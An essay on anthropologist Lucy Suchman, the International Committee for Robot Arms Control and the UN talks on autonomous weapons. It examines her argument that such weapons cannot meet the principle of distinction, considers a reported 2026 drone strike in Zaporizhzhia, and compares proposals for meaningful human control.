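# Lucy Suchman and the International Committee for Robot Arms Control: the case for banning autonomous weapons

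## Lucy Suchman, ICRAC and the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

Lucy Suchman is an anthropologist who studies how people work with machines. She is professor emerita at Lancaster University in the United Kingdom and a vice-chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a non-governmental group of experts who want governments to ban autonomous weapons. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Since 2014 diplomats have discussed such weapons in Geneva under a United Nations treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). Suchman addressed the diplomats in April 2016 and argued that these weapons cannot meet the requirements of the laws of war.

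Definitions of autonomous weapons vary, and the scope of a ban would depend on which one states chose. In *Situational awareness and adherence to the principle of distinction*, Suchman (2016) took her definition from Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, and narrowed it to weapons that select human targets. She counted buildings and vehicles with people inside as human targets, but excluded defensive systems that react to an unambiguous signal from an unmanned device, such as an incoming missile.

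### Suchman at Xerox PARC

According to her *Curriculum Vitae*, Suchman joined Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC) as a research intern in 1979, took her doctorate in anthropology at Berkeley in 1984, and left PARC in 2000 as principal scientist and head of a research group on work practice and technology. In *Lucy Suchman in Conversation with Ana Gross* (2021), she recalled arriving at PARC "immersed in studies of face-to-face human interaction" and meeting people from other disciplines who seemed to be asking similar questions.

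Some of those people worked on artificial intelligence, which at that time treated intelligent behaviour as working out the steps to a goal and carrying them out. Xerox tried to build copiers on this model. Duguid (2013), in *On rereading*, explains the reasoning behind the "expert help systems": if users could not understand the machine, engineers could design the machine to understand the users and guide them to their goal. In 1983 Suchman and Austin Henderson filmed people using a new high-speed copier (Women of IxD, *Challenging the Assumptions of Technology as an Automator*) and compared what they did with the machine's instruction screens. Duguid writes that these encounters rarely went according to either the human's plan or the machine's.

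Suchman explained why in *Plans and Situated Actions*, her dissertation, which became a book in 1987. Such a help system holds a plan for each job, such as copying a bound document on both sides of the paper, and treats whatever the user does to the machine as a step in that plan. It can register a button press, but not why the user pressed the button or that two people are disagreeing about what the last instruction meant. Someone who presses the right button for the wrong reason gets the next instruction, and the misunderstanding grows. Suchman traced the trouble to the theory behind the design, which substituted plans for actions and a representation of the situation for the actual circumstances. A plan can guide what someone does but cannot specify it, because it leaves open how to carry out each step in conditions that nobody foresaw. People fill that gap as they act, mostly without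 noticing, but the copier could not. In her Geneva paper, Suchman makes the same point about soldiers and the rules of war.

The copier's designers wrote its plans by hand, so the study alone does not show how much of the finding applies to systems that learn from data.

### Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility

PARC is also where Suchman first took a public position on computers and weapons. In 1981 Severo Ornstein, who had earlier worked on a military air-defence system, started a mailing list with other PARC researchers for people worried about nuclear war. *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism* (Finn and DuPont, 2020) describes how the list became an organisation. Its members chose the name Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility in the summer of 1982 and registered the organisation as a non-profit early in 1983, the year that Suchman gives for its founding.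 She sat on the board from 1982 to 1990 and was a co-director of the Palo Alto chapter, which set the national agenda in the early years.

The group made its case mainly on technical grounds. In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a plan for automatic defences against Soviet missiles. Members replied that the software would be too large and complex to trust and that nobody could test it. In the same year DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, launched the Strategic Computing Initiative to apply AI to an autonomous vehicle, an assistant for pilots and a battle management system for aircraft carrier groups. Suchman, Ornstein and Brian Cantwell Smith, the organisation's first president, responded in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984. They wrote that AI systems "may act inappropriately in unanticipated situations", so nobody should use them to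 make decisions with potentially devastating consequences.

Inside the organisation, Suchman often led the discussion of whether to object that the militarisation of computing was wrong or that it would not work. Smith strongly favoured the second, technical objection. Suchman also took the technical side in 2016, when she told the delegates that her argument rested on empirical evidence and not on principle. Such an argument can persuade an official who does not share the speaker's morals, but unlike a moral objection, it can be refuted by better machines. It can also lose force for other reasons. Finn and DuPont find that arguments about unreliable software became less persuasive after the Cold War ended.

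### ICRAC and Stop Killer Robots

Noel Sharkey, Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow founded ICRAC in 2009. Sharkey is a computer scientist from Sheffield, and Altmann is a physicist from Dortmund. Asaro and Sparrow are philosophers, Asaro at the New School in New York and Sparrow at Monash University in Australia. ICRAC is easy to confuse with the ICRC, the International Committee of the Red Cross, but the two are separate bodies that both attend the Geneva talks.

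In their mission statement the members call for urgent international discussion of an arms control regime for military robots. ICRAC wants that discussion to consider a prohibition on developing, deploying and using armed autonomous unmanned systems, and adds that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". The remaining items reach well beyond autonomy:

- the risk that military robots lower the threshold of armed conflict
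- limits on the range and weapons of unmanned systems that a human still controls, and on deploying them in ways that threaten other states
- a ban on arming unmanned systems with nuclear weapons
- a prohibition on robot weapons in space

All ICRAC members, including Suchman, have endorsed the statement, but its position differs from the one in her Geneva paper. Its prohibition is not limited to human targets, and its sentence about killing is a moral claim that would hold even if a machine could distinguish civilians from soldiers perfectly.

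Asaro now chairs the group and Sharkey is emeritus chair. The vice-chairs are Suchman, Altmann and Elke Schwarz of Queen Mary University of London, and the secretaries are Laura Nolan and Rune Saugmann Andersen. Suchman was a member by April 2016, when she mentioned her membership in a note to her Geneva paper. ICRAC's website also has a post by her from June 2012.

ICRAC also helped to found Stop Killer Robots, originally called the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that seeks a treaty on autonomous weapons. Wareham (2016), in *Report on Activities*, names Human Rights Watch, Article 36, Mines Action Canada, PAX, the Nobel Women's Initiative, the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom and the Association for Aid and Relief, Japan, as co-founders. The campaign was already active in May 2013, when states first debated the subject at the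 UN Human Rights Council. By 2016 it was asking states to use a ban to keep "meaningful human control" over the selection of targets and every individual attack. The phrase means, roughly, that a person has the time, information and authority to judge whether a target is lawful. Asaro, Schwarz and the lawyer Thompson Chengeta are ICRAC's liaisons with the campaign.

### The principle of distinction

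International humanitarian law limits how armies may fight and protects people who are not fighting or have stopped. Its best-known texts are the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their additional protocols of 1977. The law binds both sides in a war, regardless of who started it.

Suchman's argument concerns the principle of distinction, under which attackers may aim only at combatants and military objects, never at civilians. They must also spare enemy soldiers who are surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. The first protocol of 1977 defines a civilian as someone who is not a combatant, and so gives no list of features by which to recognise one. The rule applies to weapons as well as to attacks. A weapon is unlawful in itself if nobody can direct it at a lawful target or control its effects. Even with a lawful weapon, an attack is illegal if the attacker does not direct it at a lawful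 target.

A related rule, proportionality, forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Suchman leaves it aside because, she argues, judging proportionality requires first telling civilians and combatants apart.

Article 36 of the first protocol, which gave one of the campaign's founding groups its name, also requires states to check new weapons against the law before adopting them. Governments disagree about whether these reviews and the general rules are enough. According to Wareham's record of the 2016 meeting, Australia, the Netherlands and Turkey considered existing law sufficient for autonomous weapons. The British delegates saw no need for a pre-emptive ban so long as states made sure a weapon could be used lawfully before approving it. India's delegates observed that not all states carry out reviews. China's delegates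 saw some value in reviews but said that, as a form of unilateral self-discipline, they had deficiencies.

### How the Geneva talks work

The CCW dates from 1980 and covers conventional weapons that states consider excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Its rules on particular weapons are in separate protocols, and the parties can add new ones. A ban on autonomous weapons would be a new protocol. Supporters often cite the precedent of blinding lasers, which states prohibited before armies had used them. The convention had 123 parties in April 2016 and has 128 today.

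The parties decide by consensus, so one state can stop a proposal that all the others support. Wareham's account of the April 2016 meeting shows how this affects the wording of a text. The chair, German ambassador Michael Biontino, issued three drafts of the recommendations before states accepted a fourth. Under the agreed version, states "may decide to establish" a Group of Governmental Experts to seek agreement on "possible recommendations on options". China's delegates were dissatisfied even with this but said they could live with it.

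Campaigners had met this difficulty with earlier weapons. After the parties adopted only a weak protocol on landmines in 1996, Canada took the matter to a separate process, which produced the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997. Norway did the same for cluster munitions when a CCW conference failed to deal with them in 2006, and a convention followed in 2008. By 2016 the campaign was already naming a separate process as its alternative if the Geneva talks failed.

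The talks on autonomous weapons began with three informal meetings of experts, in May 2014, April 2015 and April 2016. Attendance grew from 87 states to 90 and then 94. The Group of Governmental Experts then took over, and was meeting by November 2017. Despite its name, any interested state may take part and non-governmental organisations may attend. The change mattered because a formal group works from documents in all the official UN languages and is expected to produce a concrete result.

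Non-governmental groups cannot vote or block consensus at the talks, but they can attend and speak. In April 2016 the campaign brought about 40 people from a dozen organisations to the meeting. Nine member groups made statements, several circulated briefing papers, and the campaign held three side events for delegates. In the chair's off-the-record consultations, the campaign's coordinator, Wareham, also asked for clear language on human control.

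Individuals can also take part as expert panellists, whom the chair invites to open each session with a presentation. In 2016 he invited 34. The campaign tried to influence this choice as well. All 18 experts at the first meeting had been men, and the campaign gave the organisers a nine-page binder listing women they might invite instead. Twelve of the speakers in 2016 were women, including Suchman.

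### Which contributions are Suchman's own

Suchman spoke on 12 April 2016 in a session on working definitions. Wareham lists her both in ICRAC's delegation of seven and among five campaign members who accepted invitations to address the plenary "in their expert capacity". The second description fits the speech. Her CV lists it as service on an expert panel, without mentioning ICRAC, the paper appeared under her Lancaster title with her ICRAC membership in a footnote, and ICRAC made its own statement at the meeting. The argument is therefore her own, although ICRAC and the campaign share its conclusion that states should prohibit these weapons. The German Foreign Office published the paper later that year.

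Her ICRAC profile page, *Lucy Suchman*, has two posts, both first published on her blog, Robot Futures. One, from June 2012, is about "precision" in American targeted killing. The other, from April 2018, discusses a briefing paper on AI that the UN's disarmament research institute had prepared for the Geneva delegates. She also co-wrote the 2018 letter to Google about its military work. She has written scholarly pieces with fellow ICRAC members under their own names: a 2013 article with Sharkey on the misleading vocabulary of robotics, and a 2016 chapter with Jutta Weber on human and machine autonomy.

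Members other than Suchman have usually delivered ICRAC's collective statements. Asaro read them to the Group of Governmental Experts in March 2019 and at its informal consultations that August. At the UN General Assembly's informal consultations in New York in May 2025, Asaro spoke for ICRAC on ethics and technical questions, and Matthew Breay Bolton, another member, spoke on security. The group has also sent the UN Secretary-General written submissions on autonomous weapons in 2024 and on military AI more broadly in 2025. As a vice-chair, Suchman presumably supports these documents, but the positions in them are ICRAC's.

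## Situational awareness: why Suchman thinks autonomous weapons cannot obey the laws of war

The paper that Suchman presented on 12 April 2016 starts with how soldiers follow rules, turns to how machines follow them, and ends with a legal conclusion:

1. Military rules, including the laws of war, presuppose judgement that the rules themselves cannot specify.
2. A machine can act on its own only if its designers specify, without ambiguity, the conditions for each action.
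3. Nobody has a definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into a recognition algorithm, and the law does not supply one.
4. Autonomous weapons therefore cannot lawfully select human targets, and states should prohibit them.

Progress in AI since 2016 has done most damage to the claim about what machines need.

### Rules and judgement

Suchman calls the missing judgement situational awareness, a military term. She quotes an American army text that defines it as understanding the operational environment "in all of its dimensions", including politics and culture. Soldiers need this awareness because no order can describe in advance every circumstance in which they will have to apply it.

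For example, the laws of war forbid attacking an enemy who is surrendering, but someone who climbs out of a trench with half-raised hands may be giving up, losing their balance, or distracting attention from a comrade. The soldier has to work out which of these is happening before applying the rule. Further rules about hands and weapons would not remove this difficulty, because somebody would still have to judge whether those rules fitted the case.

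This argument extends the thesis of *Plans and Situated Actions* from photocopiers to combat. Suchman writes of the "strategic vagueness" of rules, which she does not treat as a defect, because rules work when competent people fill in what the rules leave out. Since this premise is about people, better machines do not weaken it.

### What machines need, and "wishful mnemonics"

Suchman describes a rule in AI as a condition paired with an action, where a human designer has to specify the condition. She used this definition to criticise a Pentagon planning document, the *Unmanned Systems Integrated Roadmap* for 2011 to 2036. The roadmap distinguished automatic systems, which repeat a programmed action, from autonomous ones, which would follow "laws and strategies" towards a goal even in unpredictable situations. Suchman objected that nobody can translate such laws and strategies into executable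 code. In her view, the roadmap attributed a human ability to machines without explaining how they would get it.

She and Noel Sharkey had already written about this habit in 2013, in the article "Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines". The AI researcher Drew McDermott coined the phrase "wishful mnemonic" in the 1970s for naming part of a program after the human ability the programmer hopes it will have. If a programmer calls a routine "understand", people tend to credit it with understanding, although the program would run identically whatever the routine was called.

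In 2016, Suchman used the example of "sense, think and act", a stock description of what robots do. An assembly-line robot senses and acts at a fixed spot, among parts that engineers have arranged to suit its sensors. A soldier senses and acts in open country, against people who work hard to defeat the soldier's expectations. Diplomats who hear the same three verbs used for both may assume that success in the factory will carry over to the battlefield. This warning is useful, but it only concerns how robots are described, and tests are still needed to find out what a program can do.

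### The missing definition of a civilian

Cameras and infrared sensors could already identify something as a human being in 2016. The principle of distinction also requires the attacker to know which human beings are lawful targets. Uniforms would help, but Suchman points out that combatants in contemporary wars mostly do not wear them. Recognising people by face or gait requires a database of known individuals to match against, or a profile, which will also fit some of the wrong people. The law does not help identify civilians, because it defines them only by what they are not. UN Geneva's *Autonomous weapon controls*, a news item from August 2026, also calls it "often extremely difficult" to understand who the non-combatants in a conflict zone are.

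Software can learn to recognise something without a definition. Nobody can define a cat in terms a programmer could use, but developers can train software to recognise cats using labelled photographs. This works because anyone can see whether a photograph shows a cat. But whether a man in ordinary clothes with a rifle is a fighter, a policeman or a farmer depends on facts outside the picture, such as whom he works for and what he is about to do. If the people labelling the pictures cannot tell these men apart, a model trained on their labels will not learn to do so either.

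Put this way, the premise holds for learned rules as well as hand-written ones, because the problem is missing information. Soldiers lack the same information, though they can sometimes wait, ask or look from another position. If they are in doubt, the law requires them to treat a person as a civilian. Designers could give a weapon the same default, so that it attacked only people it could positively identify as combatants. Suchman would then have to show that a weapon cannot do even this.

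### Unsolved or unsolvable

Suchman called her argument empirical and not one of principle. She also wrote that reliable distinction was "at best an unsolved problem" for machines and at worst an unsolvable one, and that she thought it unsolvable. The two statements are compatible if "principle" means moral principle, because whether machines can ever distinguish reliably is a question of fact, even if the answer is that they never will.

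However, her evidence shows only what following rules demands of people and that nobody had built a working system by 2016. To conclude that the problem is "unsolvable", she must also assume that machines will always have to work from fully specified conditions. Engineers built machines that way, but they can change their methods. The paper's conclusions also vary in strength. Its numbered summary ends with "serious doubts" about whether lawful autonomous weapons are feasible, but the next paragraph concludes that the weapons violate the law.

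A day before Suchman's panel, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, objected at the same meeting that arguments for a ban "based on the state of technology today make little sense", because technology may improve. Its *Statement at United Nations CCW Expert Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016) suggested that the sensors that let a self-driving car avoid pedestrians might one day help to avoid civilian casualties. The comparison is limited because a weapon for attacking people has to choose among them, while a car has to avoid everyone and so never needs to know who anyone is.

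Suchman's paper answers the general point by putting the burden of proof on those who expect lawful autonomous weapons, and says that general assertions of progress in AI do not meet it. This is right for the approval of a particular weapon, since a state should be able to show that its forces can use the weapon lawfully. A permanent ban needs more justification, because it would still bind states after the evidence had changed. An unsolved problem justifies keeping the weapons out of service until somebody solves it. CNAS suggested asking which decisions people should keep even if they had all the technology they could imagine. Suchman's argument about distinction does not answer that question, though ICRAC's mission statement gives a moral answer to it.

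### AlphaGo Zero and systems that learn

The second premise fits software that follows hand-written rules. By 2016 many AI systems learned from data instead. Suchman argued in a footnote that learning does not solve the problem, because the algorithms still rely on "specified data formats rather than open-ended horizons of input". This was a fair description of the image classifiers of the time, which sorted pictures into categories their developers had fixed beforehand. But the argument does not hold for all learning systems, because data can have a fixed format, as a photograph does, without that limiting what it can show.

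Suchman gave a better answer two years later. Before the Geneva meeting of April 2018, the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) issued a primer on AI for the delegates. It named no authors but thanked Paul Scharre of CNAS. The primer opened with the field's "rapid advances" and cited AlphaGo Zero as evidence. This program, made by Google's sister company DeepMind, learned the board game Go by playing against itself and became better than any human player. The primer acknowledged that such methods suit narrow problems with a clear goal, a constrained environment and interactions a computer can simulate.

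In *Unpriming the pump*, Suchman (2018) replied that these conditions were reasons for caution about military uses, although the primer's tone suggested a breakthrough. In Go, the rules define every legal move and a program can calculate who has won, but war has no such score. A simulator could penalise a program for killing civilians only after its makers had decided which of the simulated people were civilians, which is the decision in dispute.

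Suchman found that people contribute to the other kinds of machine learning too. Supervised learning needs examples that people have labelled. Unsupervised learning finds patterns in unlabelled data, but people must judge which patterns matter. The primer concluded that more intelligent systems could receive more autonomy and would succeed with it. She called this a logical leap, because the same document described every existing AI system as "narrow", able to do only one kind of task, and many methods as hard to predict and verify.

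### What AI can do in 2026

The concession about narrow AI is out of date. The general-purpose models of 2025 and 2026 work across many fields, process pictures as well as text, and answer questions that nobody listed when training them. Given a photograph of a soldier with raised hands and the rule on surrender, such a model can explain how the rule applies and what further information is needed. Suchman wrote in 2016 that there was no evidence of progress in giving machines this ability to match a rule to an actual situation. There is now plenty of evidence, and the premise that designers must spell out the conditions for every action no longer holds either.

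Sensible answers about clear photographs do not show that a weapon could apply the rule reliably enough to be lawful. Showing that would require measuring how often a system mistakes civilians for fighters, or wounded and surrendering soldiers for dangerous ones, at combat distances, in smoke, and when people are trying to deceive it. Hardware is also a limit, because the largest models run in data centres and a drone flying without a radio link has only its onboard computer.

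### David Parnas on correctness and reliability

To explain why it is hard to show that a weapon is reliable, Suchman drew on David Parnas, a computer scientist who criticised the software plans for President Reagan's missile defence in 1985. In the sense she takes from him, software is correct if it does what its specification says, and reliable only if the specification also fits the conditions in which people use it. A warning program may correctly report every radar echo that matches its designers' description of a missile and still raise a false alarm because the rising moon produces a similar echo.

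Engineers can check correctness in simulation, but a simulation contains only what its makers thought to include. To establish reliability, engineers need repeated trials in realistic conditions or experience of the system in use. Suchman held that neither is possible for complex weapons with deadly consequences.

Armies using cheap drones in a long war can get the experience that Parnas asked for, if they accept the deaths that come with it. Missile defence could not be tested this way because nobody could rehearse a Soviet nuclear attack. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises an investigation by *The New York Times*, reports Ukraine's statement that Russia had been testing autonomous drones in Zaporizhzhia since May 2026. It also cites Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, who said that Ukraine was testing systems in Crimea that select their own targets.

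That experience may still teach them little about distinction. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) notes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that when an enemy jams the radio link, nobody can verify what a drone saw or targeted, even afterwards. Its makers may therefore learn that it exploded but not whom it killed.

### Places without civilians

Some opponents of a ban avoid the problem of recognising civilians by imagining places that have none, where any human body would be a lawful target. Suchman replies, again in a footnote, that war is moving in the opposite direction, towards combat zones with fluid and disputed boundaries. She may be right about the trend, but there are exceptions, such as a warship at sea or a stretch of front line that every civilian has left.

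The exceptions matter because the law places the duty to distinguish on people. As CNAS put it, weapons are "tools in the hands of humans and not combatants themselves". If a commander knows that an area contains only enemy soldiers, the weapon does not need to be able to tell soldiers from civilians. The principle of distinction bans a weapon outright only if nobody can direct it at a lawful target or control its effects. The largest gap between Suchman's premises and her conclusion is that a machine's inability to recognise civilians does not prove this.

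Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports one such attack in Ukraine, about two years before his article, in which ten autonomous drones hit a field near Bakhmut and killed at least two soldiers. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, said that AI had identified the targets. He said of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead."

Soldiers who are surrendering or badly wounded keep their protection even where there are no civilians, and a weapon that kills everyone cannot spare them. The same is true of an artillery shell, and armies use artillery lawfully. But the law protects anyone whom the attacker should recognise as out of the fight, and a drone that films each person at close range arguably gives the attacker a better chance to recognise such people than an artillery gunner has.

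### The strike in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026

On the evening of 6 July 2026, RBC-Ukraine's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* (2026) reported that a Russian drone had hit a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine. The regional governor said two people had been killed and nine wounded, including an eight-year-old boy. The report did not mention autonomy. The death toll later rose to three: Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

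Seven weeks later *The New York Times* reported that the drone had chosen its final target itself. Operators had sent it towards a particular petrol station, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises the investigation. For the last part of the flight the drone relied on software reportedly trained to recognise propane tanks. It failed to get round a building near the station and exploded there.

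The evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators, so it is largely from one side in the war. According to Meduza, they say the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and that the group of about six that included this one transmitted no radio signals. That rules out ordinary remote control, but would also fit a drone flying to fixed coordinates. Their stronger evidence is a small Nvidia computer whose unencrypted contents included images of the terrain and code that, the experts said, showed which kinds of target the drone was meant to attack. Officials let the reporters photograph such computers in the wreckage of two other drones. The *Times* article did not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three civilians.

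The UN and the Red Cross were more cautious. Neither had confirmed the use of autonomous weapons on the battlefield, according to an Associated Press story of 25 August carried by ABC News, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* (2026). In a joint appeal that day, their heads, Guterres and Spoljaric, said the world was "dangerously close" to machines autonomously targeting humans, which implies that they did not think this had happened yet.

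If the Ukrainian account is right, the software's only task was to find an object that looked like a propane tank. Recognizing propane tanks, even perfectly, would not show whether an attack met any of the law's requirements. A propane tank is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A tank that supplies an army looks the same as one that supplies households. The attacker must also take precautions to spare civilians nearby and must call off a disproportionate attack.

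That supports Suchman's view that identifying a thing and judging whether one may attack it are different tasks, but it is poor evidence that autonomy caused the deaths. People chose the petrol station, and if it was not a lawful target, attacking it with a shell or a piloted drone would have been just as illegal. The immediate failure was in steering. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim", but by The Insider's account they also selected the place. They gave up the chance to call off the attack if they saw people there. An operator watching the camera could have called it off, and perhaps software could have too, if it held fire whenever it detected a person, which is much easier than distinguishing civilians from soldiers.

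As the reports describe them, neither the Zaporizhzhia drone nor the ones near Bakhmut attempted the distinction that Suchman said machines could not make. The first searched for propane tanks, and the others attacked whatever was in the field. The Zaporizhzhia drone may not fit her definition of an autonomous weapon, which covers weapons that target people or the buildings and vehicles they occupy, so a ban limited to those targets might have left it legal.

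## Human control: what Suchman and ICRAC want prohibited, and what states have agreed

Whether a ban would have covered the Zaporizhzhia drone depends on how it defines the prohibited weapons. Suchman's definition covered only weapons that select and attack human targets in ways that preclude "deliberative and accountable human intervention", and she exempted defences against uninhabited devices. ICRAC's proposals have always been broader than hers, but ICRAC is now more permissive than Suchman on vehicles with crews.

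### Where autonomy begins

In an appendix to her paper, Suchman answered questions that the chair of the 2016 meeting had sent the panellists. One was whether indicators such as physical characteristics and the level of human control could measure how autonomous a weapon is. She replied that people can measure degrees of automation, but that autonomy is not a matter of degree. In her view, it begins at a "discontinuity", where the system is no longer built to require human control over selecting and attacking targets.

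Suppose an army automates a drone in stages. Software first steadies the flight, then picks out people in the video, then recommends one of them as a target. Each stage makes the drone more automated, but on Suchman's account it is not autonomous as long as a person must judge the target before it can attack. It becomes autonomous if engineers remove that requirement, even if they change nothing else. Because this definition doesn't depend on how sophisticated the software is, it covers even a gun that fires at anything warm. Diplomats could therefore write a prohibition without first agreeing on what counts as AI.

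Suchman told the chair she assumed that states could assess how a weapon selects targets well enough to make a ban practicable. She did not say how they would do this. The requirement for human approval may be a few lines of code, which an army could delete without changing how the drone looks. This makes any ban harder to enforce, however well states define the weapons.

The line she draws is also less sharp than the word "discontinuity" suggests. Her working definition excludes a weapon that attacks on its own unless a supervisor stops it, because the design does not preclude human intervention. Her answer to the chair includes the same weapon, because it does not require human control. Another answer helps to settle this by making the test for human control "the possibility of making a deliberative judgment regarding the lawfulness of targets". A supervisor with clear video and several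 minutes may have that possibility, but one with blurred video and ten seconds does not, even with a stop button.

### Time, and arrangements of people and machines

In February 2016 Christof Heyns and Maina Kiai, another UN special rapporteur, wrote that states should prohibit autonomous weapons that require no meaningful human control. Suchman added that such weapons might make control impossible. Working out whether a rule applies to a situation takes time, and armies automate to react faster. Past a certain speed, the person formally in charge can only accept what the machine proposes. She compares this with launch on warning, the policy of firing nuclear missiles before the enemy's have landed, which leaves leaders minutes to decide whether an alarm is real. In her view, the usual remedy, "human-machine teaming", works only if designers keep the system slow enough for people to judge,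 which limits how far an army can automate.

The argument applies best to fast fighting in which the enemy sets the pace. An army planning to destroy a bridge can take days to decide, and a faster drone does not shorten that time. Suchman exempts missile defence, where the time pressure is extreme. Where the argument holds, it supports an international agreement, because a state cannot slow down its opponent's weapons by slowing down its own. But armies that doubt their opponents would keep such an agreement have the same reason to refuse it.

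Suchman also argues that autonomy is a capacity that a particular arrangement, or "configuration", of people and technologies makes possible, not something that belongs to a person or a machine alone. She and Jutta Weber discussed the subject at length in *Human-machine autonomies* (2016). An operator who watches one drone, has several minutes for each target and may refuse to attack can take responsibility for the result. The same operator can no longer do so if they have to watch twenty drones of the same type and get three seconds for each target.

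This fits awkwardly with a sharp legal line, because time, information and workload all vary by degrees. If autonomy depends on them, nobody can tell from the drone alone whether it is autonomous. Laws often draw a line across a scale, as speed limits do, but Suchman's line depends on a yes-or-no question, whether the system requires a person's judgement before it attacks. A system can require that judgement and still leave the person no chance to make a good one. A treaty based on both her claims would ban designs that leave no room for judgement and regulate training, time and workload for the rest, but her 2016 paper proposes only the ban.

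Suchman's chapter in Bächle and Bareis' *The Realities of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) is about extending meaningful human control from military operations to democratic governance, which presumably means that parliaments and voters would also have a role in that control.

### ICRAC's conditions for human control

At the first Geneva meeting in May 2014, ICRAC (2014) asked for a pre-emptive ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. Jürgen Altmann, who read the opening statement, urged states to consider weapons not meant to kill, as well as policing and border control. Suchman's paper deals only with lethal weapons in armed conflict. In its closing statement, ICRAC (2014) accepted that a general ban might allow "certain purely defensive, automated systems", which is close to Suchman's exemption.

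That November Noel Sharkey, speaking for ICRAC (2014), told states that if they promised a human in the loop or "appropriate judgement", the group wanted to know exactly what they meant. By August 2018 ICRAC (2018) had three conditions of its own:

- A commander or operator has full situational awareness of the target area for every attack and can react to anything that has changed since the planning.
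- That person thinks actively about every attack, with enough time to consider what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what else the attack may harm.
- There is a way to suspend or abort every attack quickly.

ICRAC required the people in charge to have situational awareness, which Suchman had said machines lack. Taken literally, the conditions would rule out much more than autonomous weapons. Artillery crews cannot call back a shell, and they seldom know everything that is happening where it will land. ICRAC called the conditions an ideal and, when Peter Asaro repeated them in March 2019, a starting point for discussion.

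In the same speech, ICRAC (2019) distinguished control in use, which concerns what the operator must do, from control by design. Control by design applies Suchman's requirement that control be built in: engineers must make weapons that cannot operate without meaningful human control.

### Five levels of control

In August 2019 ICRAC (2019) complained that the chair's latest draft did not mention human control, and offered delegates a working paper on the subject by two ICRAC members, Daniele Amoroso of the University of Cagliari and Guglielmo Tamburrini of the University of Naples. *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?* (2019) gives the human three functions: to prevent unlawful attacks when the machine goes wrong, to make it possible to hold someone accountable, and to ensure that a moral agent makes decisions about people's lives.

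Amoroso and Tamburrini reject two simpler approaches. The first, proposed by Dutch diplomats, would let a commander's planning count as control, but a weapon that searches for targets after launch may find some that the commander never considered. The second, a single strict rule for every weapon, would avoid this problem but would prohibit missile defences that almost nobody worries about. Amoroso and Tamburrini instead use a scale adapted from Sharkey's work.

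| Level | Who does what | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses | By default |
| 3 | Software selects the target and a person must approve it | For targets mapped in advance, or in structured settings where a person confirms that there are no civilians |
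| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a supervisor can stop it | For defending sites or vehicles with people in them |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks without further human involvement | Never |

States would have to agree on the exceptions. Weapons that loiter, learn or operate in swarms are harder to predict, so they would need more human control.

Suchman's discontinuity falls between levels 3 and 4, because a weapon at level 4 no longer needs a person in order to attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini place their absolute prohibition one level higher. Suchman also defines the defensive exception by what the weapon attacks, while they define it by what the weapon protects. A gun that guards a base by firing at people who approach it would not qualify under her definition but could qualify under theirs as worded. Their examples, the American Phalanx, the Israeli Iron Dome and the German MANTIS,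 all intercept incoming fire, so Amoroso and Tamburrini probably did not intend to allow such a gun, but a treaty would need tighter wording to exclude it.

*Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021) bases the default rule on uncertainty about how autonomous weapons will behave, so states could add exceptions as testing reduced that uncertainty. The requirement for a moral agent is a separate condition that better testing would not remove.

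### Prohibiting some weapons and regulating others

By 2024 ICRAC had replaced its demand for a general ban with a combination of prohibitions and restrictions. In its submission, reproduced in the UN Secretary-General's report *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024), ICRAC endorsed the Red Cross's "two-tiered approach". States would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict the others in time, area, scale and type of target. The proposed treaty would also cover police and border forces, as well as software that generates targets for people to attack.

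Under the ICRAC proposal, a machine could select only objects that are military by nature, never civilian or dual-use ones. A propane tank at a petrol station is not military by nature, even if it supplies an army. If the Ukrainian account is right, the proposed treaty would have forbidden the Zaporizhzhia attack, but Suchman's narrower definition may not cover it.

Suchman takes a stricter position than ICRAC on tanks. She counts occupied vehicles as human targets, so she would ban a drone that finds and attacks tanks by itself. The *Statement on Ethical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025), which Asaro delivered for ICRAC in New York, treats such weapons as permissible if humans can safely supervise them. He argued that attacking a tank and accepting that its crew may die differs morally from attacking the crew. In his view, someone who designs a weapon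 to target people has approved their deaths in advance and made killing them the goal, even though the purpose of force in war is to remove a threat.

The distinction is hard to maintain. An army that destroys an occupied tank expects to kill the crew, and an army that shoots at infantry is usually also trying to remove a threat. A better reason for treating tanks differently is that civilians rarely drive them, so software is less likely to mistake them for something protected. That reason comes from Suchman's own argument about distinction, and it counts against her putting every occupied vehicle in the same category. It does not address crews that are surrendering or civilians standing nearby. Asaro himself said that weighing harm to civilians against military advantage is a moral judgement that no program can make, so a person must make it even in the attacks on tanks that ICRAC would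 permit.

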